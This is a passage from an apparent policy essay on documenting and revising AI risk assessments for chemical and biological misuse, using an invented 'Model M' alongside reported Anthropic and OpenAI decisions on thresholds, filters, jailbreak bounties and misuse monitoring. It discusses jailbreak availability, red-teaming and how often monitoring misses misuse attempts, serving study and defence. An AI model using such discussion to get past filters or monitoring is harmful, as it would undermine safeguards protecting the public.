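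The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) covers a written survey in rounds, Cooke's method, and the Sheffield method, in which a group works with a facilitator towards one probability distribution. It also assigns framing the question, choosing the experts and running the sessions to different people. In an AI company, this division would make it harder for a product team to choose a panel sympathetic to its product.

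Cooke's method is difficult to use for CB misuse risk because good seed questions are scarce, though laboratory trials can supply some. In its study of the trial by Hong and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 77 forecasters on 12 questions about the trial's results. The 15 most accurate put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Weighting by accuracy would have changed the estimate only modestly, and forecasters who predict trial results well may not predict attacks well.

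Whatever the method, the record should keep the exact question, what the experts had read before answering, each person's first and final answers, their reasons and the pooling rule. First answers matter because panel members' answers converge. The Institute's forecasters gave estimates of outbreak risk that were much closer together after they learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts. Some had presumably learned something, and others may have followed the group.

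The rule for pooling expert estimates can affect the result as much as the experts do. Suppose five specialists estimate how often Model M's help would be decisive, and answer 0.4%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. Their median is 1%, the figure used in Model M's chain. Their average is 2.8%, which would raise the chain's median from 0.1% to 0.28%. The chain's range for this input stops at 3.2%, so the team has in effect overruled the specialist who answered 10%, and the entry should explain why.

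Experts' reasons can also expose a mistake in the pooled figure. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), specialists estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed with malware if it had a model that could solve cyber tasks of increasing difficulty. The paper draws a smooth curve through the average answers and warns against reading precise probabilities from it. Several specialists said the fourth and fifth tasks were on a different level from the rest, which suggests a jump that a smooth curve would hide. An appendix contains every anonymous estimate, so readers can check whether the jump is there.

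### Is the number worth having?

Sceptics object that multiplying guesses produces another guess that looks more scientific. Nobody has measured how often Model M's help would be decisive. The 1% came from five people, yet "0.1% a year" looks like a figure an engineer might calculate for a bridge. A simulation with 100,000 runs adds to that impression, so readers trust the inputs more than the evidence justifies.

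Righetti warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split an event into many steps, hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, and get a number that is too low when they multiply the steps together. Six steps at 80% each come to 26%, even if the assessor would have called the whole sequence likely. Righetti asked for an overall estimate as well as the inputs, which gives some protection. A recent, heavily discussed incident can bias estimates upwards.

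Similar chains can also lead to opposite conclusions. For both nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents, Righetti cites published models that have much the same structure but widely different results. For terrorism, some specialists recommend semi-quantitative analysis, which combines simple numbers with a discussion of what they leave out.

The nuclear example also supports using numbers. Two people who each call a risk "serious" may never discover that they disagree, but if each builds a chain, they can see which step they disagree on. Righetti's reviewers split over whether people with technical degrees are more or less likely than others to become terrorists, with at least two on each side. His chain also showed an interaction between two inputs that few people would have guessed from a verbal description. Raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone left the central estimate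 below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their willingness to try to 1 per million alone left it below 33,000, but both changes together took it above 100,000.

Numerical forecasts can also be proved wrong, while vague ones rarely can. Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, the median forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected 12% of novices to finish the core tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI. In the trial, 6.6% finished with only the internet and 5.2% with AI. Virologists had expected 30% and 40%, and superforecasters 8% and 16%, although the differences between these groups of forecasters could have been due to chance. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

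Nobody could score the outbreak estimates in this way, because a few years without an attack hardly test a risk that small. The best argument for recording a number therefore applies most to the links in the chain and least to their product. A team that records both should present the product as a summary of its assumptions and expect to learn mainly from the links.

### Rounding a number or leaving it out

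A probability calculated by multiplying judgements together rarely justifies more than one significant figure. Righetti's tables give the upper end of one range as 12.75%, where "about 10%" would have been as informative. If the errors for Model M are independent, the team could write "about 1 in 1,000 a year, with a 90% range from roughly 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 140". If the team thinks the errors are probably positively correlated, "between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 30" would better reflect its uncertainty.

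Teams should round probabilities to significant figures rather than decimal places. Righetti's detailed table lists other people's laboratory success at 0.05%, but his summary tables show about 0.1%. Rounding 0.05% to one decimal place doubles it. Teams should also round only the final result and keep the unrounded inputs in the file, because rounding at every step can noticeably change the product.

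In some cases the record is better without a number:

- If nobody has defined the event, the definition has to come first.
- If experts disagree about the mechanism, two conditional estimates are better than one blend. In the survey Righetti used, answers about whether a release could start an epidemic fell into two clusters. His central 20% may describe a view that few of the experts held.
- If the plausible values for one input differ by a factor of a thousand or more, the product mostly reflects whichever value the team happened to pick. The team can give estimates for the other links and leave this one blank.
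- If the basis for an input is too sensitive to publish, the public version can give the figure and state that the reasoning is elsewhere. Righetti did this for the chance of an epidemic, and offered further details to some decision-makers on request.

A team that leaves out a probability still needs to write an entry, because a blank field could mean that the team forgot to assess the risk or thought it was zero. For Model M's pilot with biological design software, the invented record reads: "The team gives no probability because the chain above assumes a person asking for advice, and nobody has tested how much the software changes what that person could do. The team would estimate this input after a trial with at least 40 participants."

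## How does an uncertain assessment lead to a decision?

Model M's team put the risk at about 0.1% a year, with a range that could stretch from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30. These figures alone don't settle whether the chief executive should release the model. Two colleagues could accept all of them and still disagree, because one thinks the model's benefits justify a 0.1% risk and the other doesn't.

The record should therefore keep three statements apart: the estimate, the confidence in it, and the rule for acting. The rule sets out what the developer will do at a given level of risk, and what it will do if the evidence can't settle the level. For Model M, with invented details, they might read:

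| Statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | About 0.1% a year |
| Confidence | Low, because the main input comes from five specialists and no trial has measured it |
| Rule | Keep the filters on unless the team can show that the risk is below 0.002% a year |

The estimate, the confidence in it and the decision rule can change for different reasons. A better trial may raise confidence without changing the estimate. Cheaper filters would change the rule even if nobody learned anything new about attackers. If the team records only "filters required", a later reader can't tell which of these changes should reopen the decision.

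### "We cannot rule it out"

When Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the uplift in the model's planning trial was just under the company's limit. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference between attack plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Since then, however, Claude had gone within a year from scoring below virology experts on troubleshooting questions to scoring comfortably above them. Anthropic later explained that the 2023 result therefore no longer settled the matter, although none of this evidence showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

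OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs software for its user. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described its approach as precautionary.

In both cases the evidence was inconclusive, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case. The main result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was compatible with the models either raising or lowering novices' success. A critic required to prove that the models were dangerous could not have done so with this trial, and neither could a developer required to prove that they were safe.

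The usual argument for putting the burden on the developer is that a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary filter. The developer also controls most of the testing. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, add that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security, especially if they assume that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop attackers. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. His case shows that a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't always stop attackers, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people who give up are rarely noticed.

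The argument against placing this burden on the developer is that the developer may never be able to meet it. Once every strong model passes the available tests, the results can't rule out the risk for any of them. By June 2026 Anthropic was prepared to classify Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reasoned that the model was generally more capable than predecessors it had already treated this way. Anthropic can thus carry the precaution it took with Opus 4 from model to model without ever establishing whether it is needed.

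A precaution can easily start to look like a finding. In the opening summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic presents the lower capability as one it judged the model to have, but in the detailed section it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed the threshold. Anthropic also spends less effort on that question once the matching safeguards are in place, since the answer then matters less to the overall risk. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it allows a precaution to last for years without anyone re-examining it. An entry such as "precaution since May 2025, never confirmed" would remind later assessors of its status.

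"We cannot rule it out" also doesn't determine what the response should be. Anthropic responded with filters and tighter security. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. If a record contains only the phrase, readers can't tell why one response was suitable and the other wasn't.

### What precaution costs biologists

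Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked question went to an older, weaker model. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted the false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

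In August Anthropic introduced a narrower filter, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A record that reported only the 85% reduction would therefore leave out the professional users whom the filter affects most.

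Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with more permissive safeguards. This replaces some blocked questions with applications and waiting times, which are also a burden. A team can count how many legitimate requests the filter stopped in a week, how many researchers applied, how long they waited and how many the vetters turned away. Without these counts, the people who decide whether to keep a precaution will see no burden from it.

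### Below the threshold, with serious uplift

Decisions were harder for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The company thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

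The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to write a plan. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

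With only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five if specialist knowledge had made no difference. The result still suggests that the specialists had no large advantage. But Anthropic describes no comparison teams without the model, so the exercise can't show how large their advantage would have been without it.

On the other side, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes detected a flaw in a plan and carried it out anyway. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to develop attack scenarios, and every plan turned out to have critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because, in its experience, AI models do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

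The company also listed as a limitation that it could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. This belongs under confidence because untested designs might work or fail, whereas the first two weaknesses are reasons to think the model less capable.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but still added the new biology filters to Fable 5 and restricted the full capabilities to vetted users. Someone who saw only the classification would not have expected these measures. The company had presumed that the model crossed the CB-1 threshold, but concluded that it did not cross CB-2 even though it was "near the border". Anthropic's record would be clearer if it stated the presumption for each threshold.

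The wording of the threshold also mattered. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had changed the test from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model that materially improves an expert team's chances could easily meet the older test. The newer wording gives assessors something specific to check, namely whether a team with the model still needs the specialist. But thezvi objects that it ignores other ways a model could help, and accuses Anthropic of moving the goalposts while also taking the danger very seriously. When a threshold has changed shortly before a close decision, assessors should record their conclusions under both wordings.

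In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with somewhat more evidence of weakness, and kept the expanded safeguards. It again cited poor ideas and strategic judgement, and added that the model sometimes misrepresented published findings and gave badly calibrated technical advice. In a new version of the crop exercise, two specialist teams slightly outscored three generalist teams, though graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart.

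This conclusion depends on weaknesses that Anthropic observed mostly in a version of the model trained to refuse less. The company suspected that these weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the final one, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. If its suspicion was right, the tests made the model look further from the threshold than it was. However, Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final version. It also mentioned "uplift trials" among its reasons, but the human results it reported for this model came from red-teaming and the crop exercise.

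MCNAIR's outside review agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but found the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have done the red-teaming, with only three on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on a sequence-design task by giving it a small computing budget. They wanted outsiders to examine the unpublished evidence, as outsiders had done for other risks. Anthropic partly addresses the computing concern in its card, where it treats automated tests as necessary but insufficient and says the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent prompting. The card does not address the request for an independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence.

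Theft is another source of doubt. In June Anthropic conceded that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards. Such a state is the kind of well-resourced actor CB-2 covers, and filters on the public service wouldn't stop it. The low rating therefore rests partly on Anthropic's view that states are not prioritizing such attempts, an assumption that should have its own entry in the register.

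### What a single label hides

Anthropic's labels combine different kinds of statement. "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" gives a likelihood and a level of confidence. "Very low but not negligible" pairs a likelihood with a hint of a rule for when to act, since a negligible risk needs no action. Neither label includes a number or the severity of the harm.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report put the chance that a given actor would attempt a novel weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. It also gave overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Thezvi asks how many actors Anthropic had in mind. Multiplying the three inputs gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one actor, which matches the overall range if there are about ten actors.

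The highest of these estimates is 400 times the lowest, yet both are classed as "low". The highest is about 0.2% a year, for an event that Anthropic expects to be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. In expected harm, that equals at least about a 2% annual chance of another COVID-19, which most people would not call low. Thezvi also thinks several of the inputs are too small and complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium".

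An undefined label can also stay the same while the facts change. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons "low" when it believed that its best model could not yet help well-resourced actors make them. In June, it thought Mythos 5 could materially improve such actors' chances, but still called the risk "low", adding "higher than for any previous model". According to ai.rud.is, the ratings for two of the four main risks rose in August, but the rating for novel weapons did not. Better safeguards might justify keeping the label, but a reader can check this only if the record describes changes in capability and safeguards separately.

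Uncertainty can also lead to a higher rating. In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Thezvi reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and chose "low" because it had become less certain. For automated AI research, Anthropic instead rated the risk "low" and stated separately that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The separate statement is more useful because it shows that better tests are needed, whereas someone who sees "very low" become "low" will probably assume that the danger has grown.

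### How precise does the estimate need to be?

An estimate has to be precise enough to show which option is better. To judge how precise that is, a team can calculate the *break-even risk*, the annual probability of an attack at which a safeguard prevents just enough expected harm to cover its cost. This equals the safeguard's annual cost divided by the harm it would prevent if an attack were certain without it.

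Suppose one attack enabled by Model M would cause $1 trillion of harm. Basic filters cost $10 million a year and prevent half of such attacks. Their break-even risk is $10 million divided by $500 billion, or 0.002% a year. Blocking almost all biology questions prevents 80% of attacks but costs $4 billion a year, mostly in delayed research. Its break-even risk is 0.5%. (All these figures are invented, and each option is compared with having no filters.)

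Expected harm depends on the mean of Model M's estimate, not its median of 0.1%, and the mean rises if the errors in the three inputs are positively correlated.

| Correlation between errors | Mean annual risk | Basic filters | Blocking almost all biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 1 | 0.9% | Worth it | Worth it |

The decision about basic filters is easy. Even if the errors are perfectly correlated, the 90% range starts at 0.003%, which is above the break-even risk. Spending months refining the 0.1% estimate would not change the team's recommendation to use the filters.

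The broad block saves more than it costs only if the errors in the three inputs have a correlation above about 0.6. More simulations or another decimal place wouldn't show whether they do, but the team could ask its specialists how they would change the other two inputs if they learned that the model's help was decisive in 3% of attempts, not 1%. If they would hardly change them, the errors are probably close to independent, and the broad block costs more than it saves.

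The break-even risk is also uncertain. Nobody knows the harm from an attack to within a factor of two, and a developer may reasonably spend more than the expected harm to avoid a catastrophe. If the basic filters are already running, the extra cost of the broad block must be weighed against the risk that remains with those filters in place. Recording the calculation lets a reader change any of these figures.

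In February Anthropic stated that its continued development and deployment passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because this work kept the company able to do beneficial things. The summary of its report gives no level of risk at which that conclusion would change. Thezvi sees merit on both sides but points out that the company can't be objective about it. Even a rough break-even level of risk would give outsiders something to dispute.

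### Recording dissent

Dissent is most useful when the record shows which of the three statements it concerns. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research, and criticised the rigour of the argument. A critic can hold this view and still think the risk is very low, so the dissent is about confidence. A colleague who accepts the estimate and the evidence but would not take the risk disagrees only with the rule, and further testing will not settle that disagreement.

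The record also needs to state each side's position in a disagreement. A reader who knows only that Anthropic's staff debate the size of the biological risk can't tell whether the two sides differ by a factor of two or a thousand. The Mythos 5.1 card gives more detail, showing each expert's rating of the model's uplift separately on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists rated it 3, meaning its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third rated it 0. The card doesn't explain the 0, so readers can't tell whether the third chemist used the model badly, had a harder problem or noticed errors that the others missed.

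A dissent should also stay in the record even after the arguments have changed. When METR updated its review, it kept the original public and explained the differences in an appendix.

To decide which disagreements belong on the first page, the team can rerun the calculation with each dissenter's figure and see whether the decision changes. One of the five specialists on Model M thought the model's help would be decisive in 10% of attempts, where the team used 1%. Using 10% raises the median risk to 1% a year, which is enough to justify the broad block. The lowest answer, 0.4%, gives a median risk of 0.04% a year, which is still 20 times the break-even risk for basic filters.

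The fictional entry reads: "Specialist 5 disputes the estimate. She expects the model to help people recover from failed experiments, which our written trial did not test. If she is right, we should block almost all biology questions. The chief executive has read her reasons, opened the public service with basic filters, and ordered a trial of this kind of help before deciding whether to adopt the broader block."

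## When should the record be revised, and who checks it?

When the chief executive opened Model M's public service, she also ordered a new trial, whose result could make the team's record out of date. Most events that could do this can't be scheduled, such as someone finding a better way to prompt the model or a filter failing. But the team can decide in advance which events will lead it to review the record and which part it will reconsider first.

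### Triggers for revision

The last column of this table gives invented triggers for Model M.

| Event | What to reopen first | Trigger for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The capability judgement and any borrowed evidence | The new model scores 5 points higher on any proxy task |
| Better elicitation | Results that helped to clear the model | A new method raises Model M's own score by 5 points |
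| New tools or users | The affected rows of the context table | Any tool that acts outside the chat, or 20% more users in one context |
| A failed safeguard | Every rating that relies on that safeguard | Any unfiltered traffic outside a listed exemption |
| Observed misuse | The description of attackers and the estimated number of attempts | One confirmed request for help with a weapon |
| A new study | The assumption that the study tests | A result that meets the assumption's warning sign |
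| A fixed date | Entries that nothing else has reopened | Every six months |

Revising the record only on fixed dates can leave long gaps. Anthropic's August risk report covered information only up to 15 July, and the next may come six months later, so a problem that arose on 16 July could stay out of a risk report until mid-February. Anthropic may include information from after the cutoff, but doesn't guarantee that it will be complete.

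Very frequent reviews can lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late to improve its elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. It also required new tests after a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with how efficiently the developer used it.

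The current policy adds triggers based on events. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, but this trigger covers only misalignment and automated research. An internal model that improved only at biology would not trigger an analysis. Capabilities usually improve together, so this gap may rarely matter, but a biosecurity team that copies the rule should add biology.

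In its February report, Anthropic listed changes it was watching for. One was the black-market price of jailbreaks, which has a natural threshold because the company pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many dangerous questions. A higher black-market price would suggest that finders have a reason to sell elsewhere. Anthropic also sent identical test prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms to check that the filters blocked the same content. These tests did not expose the missing filters on its contractor platforms, and a trigger based on such tests can reveal missing filters only on the platforms they cover.

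A team should revisit an assumption when a relevant new study appears, whether the findings are alarming or reassuring. Brent and McKelvey challenged the importance of tacit knowledge, while Hong and colleagues detected no benefit from AI on the main outcome of their laboratory trial. If a team responded to only one of these kinds of study, its risk estimate would keep moving in the same direction.

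### What observed misuse can show

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of the report's seven areas. According to WDBO, one of the biological cases involved a request for help making a virus more harmful.

Such cases are good evidence against an assumption that nobody will try, but they don't reliably show how many people do, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases from those it had found. If a developer confirms three attempts in a year and its monitoring finds half of all attempts, there were probably about six. If its monitoring finds 5%, there were probably about 60. The developer can estimate the share its monitoring finds by planting test conversations.

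The cases don't measure uplift either. Someone who asked for help may have received a refusal, or useful advice they lacked the equipment to follow. The entry should therefore record what the person requested separately from what the model supplied. A confirmed request is a reason to revise the estimated number of attempts. It affects the capability judgement only if the transcript shows the model doing something the team's tests had missed.

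Anthropic found only one case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, which was illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers). The models' safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have preferred older models, because Fable 5 came out only in June and initially blocked almost all biology questions. Some attempts may also have escaped notice. If monitoring has an independent 20% chance of detecting each of ten attempts, it has about an 11% chance of missing them all.

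### Keeping the old text

A revised record should keep the old wording, its date and the reason for the change. If Model M's team overwrites an entry in August, a later reader may think the chief executive had the August evidence when she made her decision in June.

Each rating also needs two dates, one for when the team made it and one for the period it describes. Anthropic's published rating for known weapons was higher in August than in February, but the company has since raised its February rating too. Much of the apparent rise is therefore a correction, which anyone plotting the two published ratings would mistake for a trend.

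Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows how to preserve a goal after completing it. In February the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that would work at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find them. The archive keeps the original wording, the target date of 1 January 2027 and the company's "moderate confidence" of success, and adds the completion date, 6 October 2026. A percentage would have been more useful than "moderate confidence", because Anthropic could then have compared a series of such predictions with the outcomes. The success is also a reason to revise the record, since a better method may find weaknesses that earlier testers missed.

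A log should also record changes in evidence, assumptions, weights and the threshold separately, because they can cancel out. Suppose a new trial leads Model M's team to double its estimate of how often the model's help is decisive, from 1% to 2% of attempts. In the same month, the team decides that it had assumed too little policing, and halves the share of attempts that get past every other barrier, from 10% to 5%. The median risk is still 0.1% a year. If the team logged only "no change", it would hide both revisions, and a reader who rejected the new policing assumption would not know that their own estimate should now be 0.2%.

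### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons more than once. In March 2025 it introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By February 2026 it was describing the people involved more broadly, and in May it changed the test again. This table compares the February wording with the current wording.

| Element | February 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 | Probable effect of the change |
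|---|---|---|---|
| The model's contribution | "Significantly help" a threat actor | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | Harder to cross |
| The people | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
| The work | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design and deploy one from end to end | Harder to cross |
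| The harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to cross |
| The comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier to cross than with a baseline that includes today's models |

Thezvi's objection to the new wording concerns only the first row. Anthropic also lowered the level of harm required, so a model could in principle cross the new threshold without crossing the old one.

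Anthropic wrote in its change log that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports that Anthropic called the revision a clarification, not a substantive change. Anthropic used this description in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released two days after the wording took effect.

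If a revision only clarifies a threshold, every model should stay on the same side of it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant actors but did not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, that uplift might have been enough to meet the threshold, unless the resulting weapons fell short of the higher level of harm. The change therefore looks substantive. Judging the same model under both wordings would settle whether it is.

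Even if the new wording is better, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 under the old wording and Mythos 5 under the new one, so a chart that marks both as "below CB-2" compares them against different thresholds. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of this version of its policy, so readers can find the exact changes. A log entry should also name the existing judgements that the change affects.

### Checking an earlier prediction

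Whoever revises the record should also revisit old forecasts. In February, Anthropic revisited its 2025 prediction that public jailbreaks would be available at most one day in every five to ten. It knew of no public jailbreaks in more than six months.

Over 180 days, the prediction allowed for up to 18 to 36 days with such a jailbreak. Finding none seems to show that it was too pessimistic, but the days are not independent, because a jailbreak stays available until somebody fixes it. The table shows the chance of a clear six months if jailbreaks appeared at random times and were available as often as the prediction allowed. (The calculation is not Anthropic's.)

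| How long each jailbreak lasts | If available 1 day in 10 | If available 1 day in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 17% | 3% |
| 30 days | 55% | 30% |

Six months without a jailbreak is fairly strong evidence that jailbreaks are available less than one day in five if each lasts about ten days, but weak evidence if each lasts a month.

The result also depends on how well Anthropic could detect jailbreaks. In 2025 it described offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they happen, as a possible way to measure how often people discovered jailbreaks. By February it had given this monitoring less emphasis because it had not found the results useful enough to act on, so it had less data for testing its prediction.

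The February check now needs its own correction. Anthropic had promised in a footnote that if its filters were down and harmful questions got answers, it would treat that time as somewhat like a period with a jailbreak available, but worse. The contractor platforms had no working filters throughout the period the check covered. If contractors got answers to harmful questions, the prediction failed badly on those platforms by Anthropic's own standard, even if it held for the public service.

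Anthropic fell short of its hopes for fixing privately reported jailbreaks, but nobody can check by how much because it didn't state those hopes as a number. If it had written "We expect to fix at least 80% within 14 days", the next team could have compared that forecast with the results.

### A change-log entry for Model M

In this fictional entry, a trial has shown the warning sign for the assumption that a novice would need at least four weeks of help.

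| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.3, dated 21 August. Replaces 1.2, dated 1 June, which remains in the file. |
| Trigger | Novices with one day of access scored 84% as well as novices with four weeks. The warning sign was 80%. |
| Change in evidence | Added the new trial, which had 80 participants. |
| Change in assumptions | Old: "would need help from Model M over at least four weeks". New: "may get most of the useful help in one day". |
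| Change in weights | None |
| Change in threshold | None |
| Effect on ratings | Both public-service rows rise from "low" to "moderate". Other contexts under review until 4 September. |
| Effect on probability | The team has withdrawn "about 0.1% a year" until its specialists revise their estimates. |
| Earlier prediction | On 1 June the team gave a 25% chance that the trial would meet the warning sign. |
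| Decision | The chief executive will reconsider the broader biology block on 28 August. |
| Withheld from the public version | The trial's tasks. An outside biologist has read them and agrees that they support the change. |

The capability threshold and the model are the same as in June, so readers can see that the rating rose because of what the team learned about brief help. The 25% prediction may still have been reasonable, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time.

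### Legal duties

Some revisions are now legal duties or commitments to a regulator. The main requirements for large developers are:

| Law or code | What to document | When to update or report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | A safety framework, and a report on each model with systemic risk for the EU's AI Office | When the case for accepting the risk may no longer hold; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. |
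| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessment | Review the framework yearly; publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 and later amended. Takes effect on 1 January 2027. |

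The EU code's triggers are the closest to those above. New capabilities, changed uses, serious incidents and better testing methods can each require an updated model report. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

A dated log can also show what a developer knew when it published a rating. This matters under SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts some that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the same law, a developer that redacts a required document must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

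The team should also check that its terms match the legal ones. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, and the company deals with legal definitions in separate documents. The probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths would therefore not be the probability of an incident that meets California's definition, and one new finding may require changes to both sets of documents.

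State requirements may change again, so Illinois's SB 315 should have its own entry that records the version consulted and its legal status at the time. A federal law could also override state rules. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced a substantial amount of state law.

### Publishing enough for others to check

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests how to share test information without helping attackers. The public tier includes the research question, general methods, who took part, main findings and limitations. Trusted experts and government agencies can also see detailed methods and a full account of how an attack might happen. The most restricted tier contains specific model weaknesses, training data and private test sets, for the few people who need them to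 reduce the risk.

Several categories can move to a more restricted tier if the results are alarming. For example, the Forum would normally name the model tested, but not if this drew attention to a serious, unfixed weakness. However, if a developer always names models with harmless results, readers may guess why it has left one unnamed. Setting a date for later publication would reduce this problem, and the Forum suggests developers could share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period such as 12 months.

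Experts disagree about how much detail to publish on elicitation. STREAM asks for these details in model reports, but the Frontier Model Forum places them in the trusted tier because they might show attackers how to get more from a model. The Forum suggests publishing the hours spent or the general approach instead. Readers could then see whether the testers had tried hard, but not whether they had used the right methods.

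Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as Anthropic did when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. Publishing the evidence for such a claim should usually be less dangerous than publishing proof that a model can do something harmful, although the test may still contain sensitive questions.

Where details must stay secret, an outsider can read them and say publicly whether they support the conclusion. This is called *third-party attestation*. Anthropic gave all the text redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) to METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A useful attestation also states what the reviewer read, what the reviewer could not see, and whether the hidden material would change a reader's mind.

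Even a short public description can make a redaction less frustrating. In February, Anthropic listed five changes to its biological safeguards since 2025 but redacted the third entirely, so readers can't tell whether that change improved protection. An invented example of a more informative entry is "One change withheld; it strengthened the checks on exempted users." An outside reviewer could confirm that description.

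### What an outside reviewer can establish

METR's review of the February section on automated research is a good example of how to check an argument, though it did not concern biology. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion, for reasons not in the report.

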